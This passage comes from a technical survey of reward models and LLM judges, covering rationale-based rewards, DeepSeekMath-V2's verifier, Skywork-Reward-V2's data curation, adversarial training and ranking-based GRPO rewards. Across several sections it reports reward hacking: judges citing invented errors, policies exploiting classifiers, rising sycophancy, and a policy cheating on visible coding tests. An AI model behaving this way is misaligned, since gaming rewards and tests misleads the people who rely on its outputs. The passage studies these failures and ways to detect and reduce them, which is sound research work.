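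Suppose there are four human items and the judge's first and third reasons match. The shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the score is (1 + 0.67) / 4, or about 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (0.25 + 0.40) / 4, or about 0.16.

A correct verdict without any matching reason therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. This is stricter than RM-NLHF, which always gives a correct verdict at least 1. Under GRPO, a lucky guess gets a negative advantage whenever another judgment in the group has a correct verdict and a matching reason.

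The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3 with each reward and kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows how the reasons changed.

| | Before training | Outcome-only | Reasons × outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other (%) | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

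Outcome-only training made the judge's reasons less like a person's. Judges trained this way also gave more reasons about style alone and more that nobody could verify. In one example, a user asks which option stops futurize, a program that updates old Python code, from adding certain imports. The annotators objected that the first answer's option was wrong. The outcome-only judge wrote that this option was the real one, while the judge trained on reasons pointed out problems with the options in both answers.

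The improvement in reasons carried over only weakly to creative writing, where consistency rose by 0.014 over the untrained model. One-sided praise nearly disappeared, but this is less surprising given that the reward for matching specific criticisms gives no credit for such praise.

Verdicts improved as well, as the next table shows. The larger model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

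| | Outcome-only | Reasons × outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, 14B | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench, 30B | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| JudgeBench, 14B | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| JudgeBench, 30B | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The 30B model's gain on RM-Bench came from chat and code. Its maths and safety scores, both already above 93, hardly changed. On the training data, the two rewards produced almost equally accurate verdicts. The benefit therefore appeared mainly on pairs unlike those in training, as one would expect if outcome-only judges had learned cues specific to HelpSteer3.

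Another possible cause is that the combined reward contains more information. It draws on several human comments per pair instead of one label, and it takes many values, so fewer groups of judgments have identical rewards. The experiment does not separate these effects from the benefit of avoiding lucky guesses.

The researchers also trained a 30-billion-parameter policy for 90 steps with each of the larger judges. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, the policy's score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the outcome-only judge and to 69.1 with the judge trained on reasons. On hard prompts, it rose from 12.6 to 19.1 and 21.2 respectively, but the difference between the judges is within the margin of error. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a superficial evaluation misses. Because the run was short, the results show that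 training with the second judge works better early on, but not that its advantage would last under stronger optimisation.

### Do the reasons decide the verdict?

A language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, so reasons written before a verdict can influence it. But the model may also select a verdict early and then generate reasons to fit it. Wang, Liu and colleagues suspect this explains the rise in one-sided praise.

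Rewarding only the reasons taught the judge to give verdicts that contradicted them. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so training did nothing to keep the two consistent. Something similar happens without training, as *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found. Judges sometimes write the correct conclusion and then give the opposite verdict to agree with a misleading note in the prompt.

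Consistency between a judge's reasons and its verdict doesn't show that the verdict is accurate either. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges can write reasons that support their verdicts even when people disagree with those verdicts. Asking for reasons did not consistently bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's.

A more direct test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the verdict and the reasons change too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models judge pairs of summaries. Most pairs were two paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program, first with the labels swapped and then with the correct ones. The models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries had not changed.

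Tapwal and colleagues then had the judges write notes with quotations as evidence, and didn't let them edit the notes before scoring. With this procedure, the judges changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Written reasons can therefore constrain a verdict if the judge has to commit to them first. But part of the effect may come from ties. With the labels hidden, judges using fixed notes declared 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie, while judges asked for a direct verdict almost never declared ties. The experiment covered only summaries and models that had not been trained as reward models.

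*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) explains why the question is hard to settle by examining a judge's internal state. Researchers can find information about the better answer in that state, and they can change the verdict by altering it. Neither result proves that the judge used this information to reach its original verdict.

The Alibaba experiments provide indirect evidence that a model's written reasons affect the accuracy of its verdicts. Both groups got more accurate verdicts by changing only the reward for reasons. But the training may have worked by changing how the model represents the answers internally, with the written reasons improving as a side effect.

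### A verifier for mathematical proofs

Both Alibaba methods need people to write down their reasons. For mathematical proofs, a judge's reasons can instead be checked directly, by checking whether the errors it reports exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used this in a system that writes proofs in ordinary language. The reward cannot be based on the system's final answer, because many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare.

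The reward model in this system is a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a mostly sound proof with small gaps scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. They then trained the verifier with GRPO. Its reward for each proof was

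1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|,

provided that it followed the required format.

This reward has the same weakness as outcome-only training on preferences. A verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 can earn the full reward even if it cites an error that doesn't exist.

DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the errors reported in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier gets no reward for a correct score supported only by invented errors.

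The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores did not change. These ratings may overstate the improvement, because the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier. In the Alibaba experiments, by contrast, better reasons did lead to more accurate verdicts.

The meta-verifier checks only the errors that an analysis reports. If the verifier calls a badly flawed proof perfect, the meta-verifier's instructions are to accept the analysis. During training, the expert's score makes up for this, because a verifier that misses a fatal error gives a score that doesn't match the expert's.

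### Training the prover

Shao and colleagues next trained a policy to write proofs, with the verifier as its reward model. An early version tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found errors. They therefore had the policy assess each proof after writing it, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is high if the score the policy gives its own proof is close to the verifier's and the errors it reports are real. The policy receives 0.24 for a worthless proof with an accurate assessment, 0 for a worthless proof that it rates as perfect, and 1 for a perfect proof with an accurate assessment. Reporting errors therefore increases the reward, and fixing them increases it more.

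As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training data. The researchers replaced most of the human labelling with repeated checks. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a problem. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labels completely, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' labels.

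Repetition helps because one valid objection is enough to reject a proof. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular error, independently of the others, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. A majority vote would almost always miss such an error. But if the verifier cannot recognise an error at all, more analyses do not help, and the proof enters the training data with a perfect score.

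For the hardest problems, the final system starts with 64 proofs, analyses each one 64 times, and rewrites the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the resulting proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human participant scored 90.

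The experts' grades are important evidence about reward hacking because they did not come from the model that supplied the reward. If the policy had only learned to fool the verifier, the experts would have rejected proofs that the verifier passed. Instead, the problems that the experts counted as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and for the others the system usually identified real errors in its own work. However, Shao and colleagues did not train a prover against a verifier without the meta-verifier, or against a classifier, so their results do not show how much it helped to check the reasons.

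## Skywork-Reward-V2 and adversarial training: better classifiers without reinforcement learning

The reasoning judges described so far competed mostly with classifiers from 2024, which had a lot in common. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the 20 best open reward models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. Several groups had tried new loss functions on classifiers built from the same Gemma model, but none beat the best ordinary one on average across benchmarks. The Skywork AI researchers suspected that the problem was the data, so they kept the Bradley-Terry loss and set out to improve the labels.

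### How people and models curated the data

The team collected about 40 million labelled pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had produced many of the labels, often with little quality control.

The first stage of curation covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. A language model described each pair, noting the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then labelled some of the pairs as a "gold" set. They could look up facts with a search engine and ask a language model to run code, but had to make the final decision themselves. At the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 annotations. Each annotation cost between $0.10 and $0.70, compared with about $5 for each pair with written reasons in *PRIMEAPE*.

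In each round, the researchers trained a classifier on labels from language models, tested it on the gold set, and searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to the gold pairs, retrieving more where the classifier did worse. If the classifier gave the correct choice in a gold pair a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is two pairs for p = 0.75 and one for p = 0.9. They then labeled each retrieved pair by a vote among strong language models, whose prompts included similar gold examples.

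The second stage dealt with the remaining pairs without human help. The researchers trained another classifier only on labels that people had verified. They kept a pair if its original label matched the preference predicted by this classifier and by either the best first-stage classifier or the language models. In all, they kept 26 million pairs. For an experimental version of the reward model, they also added discarded pairs to the training data with their labels reversed. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

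### Scores against RL-trained judges

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from Qwen3 and Llama models. The table compares the two largest classifiers with judges trained by reinforcement learning. A dash marks a score missing from the comparison.

| | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, from Llama | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 |
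| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, from Qwen3 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| J1 8B | 60.3 | 59.2 | – | 73.4 |
| J1 70B | 66.3 | 72.9 | – | 82.7 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen instruct | – | – | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen | – | – | 69.8 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, filtered vote | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | – |

The Llama-based classifier beats every judge in the table by at least 8.9 points on each test they share. It also scores 86.5 on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, about ten points above the best RM-R1 judge. Classifiers can therefore avoid the preference for elaborate style that the older classifier INF-ORM showed on this test.

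J1's smaller judge also started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so size and model family don't explain why it did worse than the classifier. But it learned from 22,000 constructed pairs, while the classifier had more than a thousand times as many, so the comparison doesn't show which design would learn more from the same data.

The choice of base model also made a large difference. Across seven benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter classifier averaged 85.8 when built on Llama and 79.3 when built on Qwen3. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3 version scored about the same as the best RL-trained judges.

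Some of these scores may be higher because the training data came from so many sources that they probably resemble at least some of the benchmarks. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on each popular public dataset. The one trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena had the highest score of these on PPE Preference, whose human votes come from the same website. It scored 69.4 there but only 61.7 on average.

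General reasoning models still judged better when a task required careful checking. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort scored 86.2, compared with 80.0 for the Llama-based classifier. The reasoning model got every coding pair right, while the classifier got 78.6% right, but it scored lower than the classifier on knowledge questions (67.5 versus 76.6). A combined vote of all the language models that had labelled the data beat even the experimental classifier on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness, but scored lower on the other five benchmarks.

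Some of the labelling models, such as o4-mini, reason before they answer, so the classifier has learned partly from verdicts reached by reasoning. This reasoning happens when the data is labelled and doesn't have to be repeated for every answer a policy writes.

### Quality and quantity

Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the data to separate the effect of better labels from that of more data. The table gives the classifiers' average benchmark scores at the start and after eight rounds of adding pairs.

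| Training data | Start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 83.0 |

More data helped very little unless the labels were good. In the second stage, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the classifier trained on the small initial dataset, but adding curated pairs kept raising scores. An 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of an early version of the collection, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM.

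Reversing the labels on discarded pairs helped only when people had guided the curation. Without that guidance, reversal barely changed the final score (74.5 with reversed pairs, 74.2 without), presumably because the models were often wrong about which labels to reverse.

The improvement also depended on what information and tools the annotators had. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a classifier's score by 0.4 points, from a starting score of 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a description of the task and its criteria, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with search and other tools.

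These results suggest that cleaner labels could explain part of the gain when a new reasoning judge beats an old classifier. RM-R1 also removed faulty pairs from its data, and J1 constructed its own pairs. The experiments that trained a judge with and without reasoning on the same pairs avoid this problem, and they generally found smaller gains.

Better labels also produced a better policy. Before reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues' Llama policy averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Training it with an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier lowered the average to 31.6, while training it with the new Llama-based classifier raised the average to 40.9. The experiment did not include an RL-trained judge.

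### Classifiers and judges in 2026

Classifiers have remained competitive in public rankings. Fein and colleagues noted in 2026 that a Skywork-Reward-V2 model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In Skywork's own comparison, the Llama-based classifier scored 84.1 on that benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter evaluator that grades answers against written criteria scored 82.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5.

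Wang and colleagues, who developed RM-NLHF, conclude from their results that generative judges gain more from added size than classifiers do. But the small classifier in their comparison came from the generation before Skywork-Reward-V2, and the large one came from a different developer, so the two differed in training as well as size. Classifiers clearly do benefit from added size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. With the data held fixed, Skywork's Llama-based classifiers averaged 72.3 at 1 billion, 77.1 at 3 billion and 85.8 at 8 billion.

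### Training on misleading inputs

Adversarial training tries to make a classifier harder to exploit by creating inputs that mislead it and teaching it to score them properly.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, apply the idea to reward models and search engines. Both score texts, so a failure is easy to define. A reward model fails if changing a rejected answer lets that answer outscore the chosen one, or if inserting an irrelevant sentence raises an answer's score.

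During training, the researchers altered each answer slightly and added a penalty to the usual loss whenever the change raised its score:

penalty = w × max(0, r(altered) − r(original))²,

where w sets the strength. If an answer scores 1.0 and its altered version 1.6, the penalty is 0.36w. If the altered version scores lower than the original, there is no penalty. The alterations included small changes to the wording and the insertion of unrelated sentences. A further method leaves the text alone and shifts the numbers that represent each token inside the model in the direction that most increases the loss. The classifier then has to rank the pair correctly both with and without the shift.

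Protecting a model against one kind of change often protected it poorly against another, so the researchers combined the methods. They tested the resulting 3-billion-parameter classifier on 100 prompts whose answers every model initially ranked correctly. An automated search made small edits, for up to 512 steps, until a rejected answer outscored the chosen one.

| | Ordinary classifier | Combined adversarial training |
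|---|---|---|
| Simple edits: search succeeded (%) | 93.3 | 62.7 |
| Simple edits: average steps | 98 | 276 |
| Plausible word substitutions: search succeeded (%) | 99.3 | 97.0 |
| Plausible word substitutions: average steps | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence raised the score (%) | 2.33 | 0.03 |
| Average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks (%) | 63.3 | 62.9 |

The trained classifier was harder to mislead. A determined search for plausible substitutions took longer but still nearly always succeeded.

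Tamber and colleagues then trained Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters against ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. With the same KL penalty, policies trained against the robust classifiers tended to stay closer to the original model. Gemini 3 Flash compared the larger policies' answers to 1,774 prompts from WildBench and Arena-Hard. Policies trained with a robust classifier won about 46% of these comparisons and lost 39% to 43%, depending on the settings. The differences were statistically significant.

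With the strongest adversarial training, the 8-billion-parameter classifier had a slightly higher loss on held-out preference data than the ordinary classifier, but the policy trained with it won more comparisons than the policy trained with the ordinary one. This suggests that robustness matters in ways a standard test can miss. Lower drift is weaker evidence of less reward hacking, because a reward that responds less to changes in an answer also pushes the policy to change less.

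### REFORM

Small edits cover only a few of the mistakes a classifier can make. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to search for other mistakes. Its method, REFORM, looks for good answers that the model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

To find good answers that the reward model underrates, the researchers start with a policy trained to give preferred answers. At each step, they take the policy's five most likely next tokens and use the reward model's scores to steer the choice towards a low reward. Because every token is among the policy's most likely, the finished answer should still be one that people would prefer. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they train a policy on reversed preferences and steer it towards a high reward.

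In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The dataset's rejected answer suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM produced a refusal that scored −3.6, even though the test was about avoiding harm. But the refusal rambled and contained garbled words, so a low score was somewhat reasonable.

The researchers generated new answers for the 5% of training pairs on which the classifier had the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. They kept the new answers that the classifier misjudged, paired each with an original answer, and retrained the classifier from scratch on the old and new pairs. The table gives results for two datasets about helpfulness and safety.

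| | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Training pairs with REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Original accuracy (%) | 63.28 | 68.75 |
| Accuracy with REFORM (%) | 62.69 | 67.01 |

The accuracy figures come from 512 test pairs per dataset, so the losses amount to about three and nine pairs and could be due to chance. On average, the retrained classifiers lost less accuracy than the originals when a language model made the preferred answers wordier, more repetitive or misspelled, but not when the capitalisation changed. Retraining from scratch was essential on BeaverTails. When the researchers only fine-tuned the existing classifier on the new pairs, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

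On BeaverTails, policies trained with the REFORM classifier gave slightly less harmful answers, according to Gemini, and remained about as readable. A classifier that learns to tolerate garbled text might encourage a policy to write it. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the policy stays close to its original model, which rarely writes such text. This argument depends on the KL penalty or a similar limit, and they do not claim that their classifier is robust to every kind of change.

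### Auditing the reward during training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector. They train one policy, the hacker, to earn high rewards without being detected, and a second model, the auditor, to recognise its exploits from the classifier's internal state. When they train the real policy, they multiply each reward by A^γ, where A is the auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and γ sets how much A reduces the reward. With γ = 1, a reward of 4 falls to 2 if A is 0.5. The formula works as intended only for positive rewards, because multiplying a negative reward by 0.5 would raise it.

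With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, ordinary training raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the auditor raised it only to 36.4%. Helpfulness was almost the same, at 79.2 and 78.6. On a coding task where the policy could cheat on visible tests, the auditor reduced cheating from 56.9% to 18.4%. Retraining the classifier once beforehand on the hacker's answers reduced it only to 32.3%, so checking answers during training worked better.

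### What developers use

Technical reports from late 2025 and 2026 describe a range of choices about reward models. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), JetBrains used no learned reward model for Mellum 2 because a program could check the answer to every training prompt, and noise from a reward model might have dominated the training signal.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter policy in eight stages. For the last stage, they used a small classifier, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-Reward-V2, with a length penalty. This stage raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard's hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1% and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. They put it last because they considered its reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit how long the policy trained on it.

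Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Nemotron-Cascade*, December 2025) used a much larger classifier, a 72-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on 82,000 pairs, and placed this stage near the beginning. They found that training a policy with this classifier first made answers less wordy and repetitive, which helped the later stages on maths and code.

The same team compared classifiers of four sizes trained on the same data. RewardBench scores rose from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 95.2 at 72 billion. A policy trained with the smallest classifier raised its reward by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped noticeably when the test controlled for style. Answer length was much more stable with the largest classifier. Training with the smallest also needed several safeguards against collapse, including a KL penalty and a limit on extreme rewards. Training with the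 largest worked about as well or slightly better without them.

Even with the large classifier, policy training was unstable on prompts unlike the classifier's training data, so Wang and colleagues used only prompts from its dataset and left out maths and competitive programming. Training with the classifier also made the policy worse at following exact instructions. They suggested that a large generative reward model might handle such instructions better.

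That same month, NVIDIA adopted a generative judge for another model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The researchers used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model as the judge. They cite earlier studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, and expected this to reduce reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also replaced its predecessor's classifier with a judge built from this Qwen3 model.

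The new judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt. With 16 answers, the number *Nemotron 3 Nano* used in policy training, it writes 120 comparisons, while a classifier would need 16 quick scores. Both projects also adjusted the rewards to favour shorter answers, so they still needed to control length after switching to a reasoning judge. The studies of RM-R1 and J1 had not tested whether such judges reduce reward hacking.

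## The RRC experiments: why a better judge may not train a better policy

*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that ranks answers more accurately than a classifier also trains a better policy. It trained a classifier and a generative judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3. The classifier learned from the labels alone, while the judge also learned to write the annotators' reasons before its verdict. The judge's training was supervised and did not use reinforcement learning.

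The judge was clearly more accurate than the classifier on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The researchers then used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and tested the policy on AlpacaEval 2, where a strong language model (here GPT-5) compares the policy's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older GPT-4 model. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 27.4% before training to 30.5% with the classifier and 31.4% with the judge. The 0.9-point gap between the classifier and the judge could easily be due to chance with 805 prompts.

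Results with larger reward models, of 8 billion parameters, were mixed. The policy trained with the judge scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, against 33.2 for the one trained with the classifier, but it did worse on three of the other four tests. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues also note a gap between generative judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in reinforcement learning, which they attribute partly to the dominance of pairwise judging.

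### From a verdict to a reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every answer, but a pairwise judge only compares two answers. The usual way to turn these comparisons into rewards, which Wang and colleagues also used in *GRAM*, is to have the policy generate a reference answer by greedy decoding. The judge compares each sampled answer with this reference, and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to the token that names the sampled answer as better.

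*RRC* sets two requirements for a good reward. It should put the answers in the right order, and the gaps between rewards should be proportional to the gaps in quality. The second requirement follows from the GRPO formula. Suppose the reward is r = bq + d, where q is the true quality, b is a positive constant and d is any constant. The group mean is then b × mean(q) + d and the standard deviation is b × sd(q), so the advantage is

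(bq + d − b × mean(q) − d) / (b × sd(q)) = (q − mean(q)) / sd(q).

The true quality would give the same advantage. The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards therefore matter, but the scale and zero point don't.

Verdict probabilities distort those gaps. Once a judge has written that the first answer is more accurate, its verdict token is almost certain. Wang and colleagues checked this on a related judge that scores single answers. After it had written its reasons, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% above 0.9, and only 11.7% in between. A high probability also reflects how confident the judge is that an answer is better, not how much better it is.

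Suppose a policy writes four answers, ranked A to D from best to worst, and A, B and C beat the reference. The table compares the verdict probabilities with each answer's number of wins against the other three.

| Answer | Verdict probability | Advantage | Wins | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.58 | 3 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.58 | 1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.01 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.34 |

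With probabilities, the policy learns only to avoid D, while with win counts it also learns to favour A over B and B over C. Using probabilities can exaggerate small differences too, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If D had also beaten the reference, with a probability of 0.98, the advantages would be the same as before, so a meaningless difference of 0.01 would affect the policy as much as a difference of 0.98.

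Wang and colleagues trained policies with a judge that gives its verdict without writing reasons, which should have improved the policies if collapsed probabilities were the only problem. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 31.4 to 32.4 with the smaller judge but fell from 35.8 to 35.1 with the larger one. Comparing an answer with a single reference may provide too little information about the answer, even when the probability is soft.

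### Rewards from rankings

*RRC* (Ranking-based Reward Construction) uses only the judge's verdicts and ignores the probabilities. In the first version of the method, the judge compares every pair of answers to a prompt, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. The judge can also vote several times on each pair.

Pairwise verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three answers, and prefers A to B by 8 votes to 0, B to C by 7 to 1, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each answer wins one pair, so all three earn the same reward. To break such cycles, the researchers use the Kemeny rule from voting theory, which picks the order that agrees with the most votes. The order A, B, C agrees with 8 + 7 + 3 = 18 of the 24 votes, more than any other order.

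Checking every possible order takes too long for large groups, so the program uses a shortcut. It accepts the most lopsided result first (A over B), then the next (B over C), and discards any later result that would complete a cycle (C over A). A then earns the reward for two wins, B for one and C for none. Leaving out the cycle removal lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger one.

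The second version compares answers with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors, instead of with each other. A copy of the policy from before training writes the anchors in advance, and an answer's reward depends on how many of them it beats. Because the anchors stay the same, the standard does not rise as the policy improves. But if the policy learned to beat every anchor, all its answers would earn the same reward and it would stop learning.

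Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when there are few of them, though Wang and colleagues present them as a way to save comparisons. Comparing m answers with each other takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, and comparing them with n anchors takes m × n, so n must be less than (m − 1)/2. For eight answers, that means at most three anchors. The main experiments used eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28.

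### Results of the ranking method

The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 difficult user requests, and WildBench has 1,024 prompts from real users.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | – |
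| Classifier | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Judge, answers ranked against each other | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge, anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Judge, anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

The best version raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.8 to 41.3. Anchors added 3.6 points and voting added 1.9. On Arena-Hard v2, Wang and colleagues report a rise from 8.0, with the judge that writes no reasons, to 11.2. A Qwen policy showed the same pattern, scoring 30.9 with verdict probabilities and 34.5 with anchors.

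The anchor runs were faster than the runs that ranked answers against each other, despite needing more comparisons. This may be because the judge can compare an answer with the anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it. Adding anchors helped, but the gains levelled off, and with 256 anchors the policy sometimes did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that so many anchors are too alike to add information.

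Ranking uses more of the judge's computation than a single comparison with a reference, so Wang and colleagues also tested both methods with the same number of judgments. With the smaller judge, repeated comparisons with one reference gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 32.8 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while ranking the answers against each other gave 36.4. So most of the gain comes from comparing each answer with several other answers.

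The experiments lack a control policy trained on the classifier's scores after converting them to ranks. Without it, they can't show whether ranking helps generative judges in particular or any reward model. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) suggests ranking may help more widely. It argues that reward models' scores vary too much in range for GRPO's group averages to be reliable, and it trains a model to rank a whole group of answers directly.

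The experiments also provide little evidence about reward hacking. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 100 steps and kept the one that did best on a validation test similar to AlpacaEval 2. If a policy later learned to exploit its judge, this procedure would have hidden the resulting decline.

### What win counts leave out

Win counts meet the second requirement only roughly, because in a ranking without cycles, neighbouring answers are always one win apart, whether they are almost equally good or very different.

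One prompt in RewardBench 2 asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has several equally correct answers. Malik and colleagues check whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Suppose a policy answers "red", "green", "blue" and "brown". A forced ranking might give them 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and GRPO would then make "blue" less likely although it is correct. Such errors tend to cancel out over many prompts if the judge chooses at random between correct answers, but they add up if it always picks the longer one.

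Anchors reduce this problem, because equally good answers can beat the same number of anchors. Another solution is a pointwise judge. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one from pairwise labels, as J1 did, partly to avoid comparing every pair of answers. But pointwise judges often fail to separate answers. When Malik and colleagues asked language models to rate answers from 1 to 10, the models tended to give the same rating to several answers to the same prompt.

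### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the spacing of rewards mathematically. It defines reward variance as the variance of the rewards for answers sampled from a policy on a given prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two randomly sampled answers. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still have a reward variance close to zero.

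They prove that low variance slows training. If V is the average reward variance at the start, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × V^(−1/3).

The constant depends on the policy, the size of the improvement and the KL penalty. When all likely answers earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, so each update barely changes the policy. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also cannot grow quickly, which keeps training slow.

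For example, a reward model that scores four equally likely answers 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, in the correct order, has a variance of 0.000125. Another scores the same answers 0.1, 0, 1.0 and 0.9, which puts two neighbouring pairs in the wrong order but gives a variance of 0.205. By the formula, the minimum training time is about 12 times as long with the accurate model. With the less accurate model, the policy quickly learns to avoid the two worst answers.

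Razin and colleagues also prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer than training it with one that ranks almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in their proof gives one very good answer a much higher reward than all the others, so the policy soon learns to write it. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

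The RRC experiments tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They compared five classifiers, trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with a perfectly accurate model made by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores. The table shows four of the reward models, normalised to the same scale.

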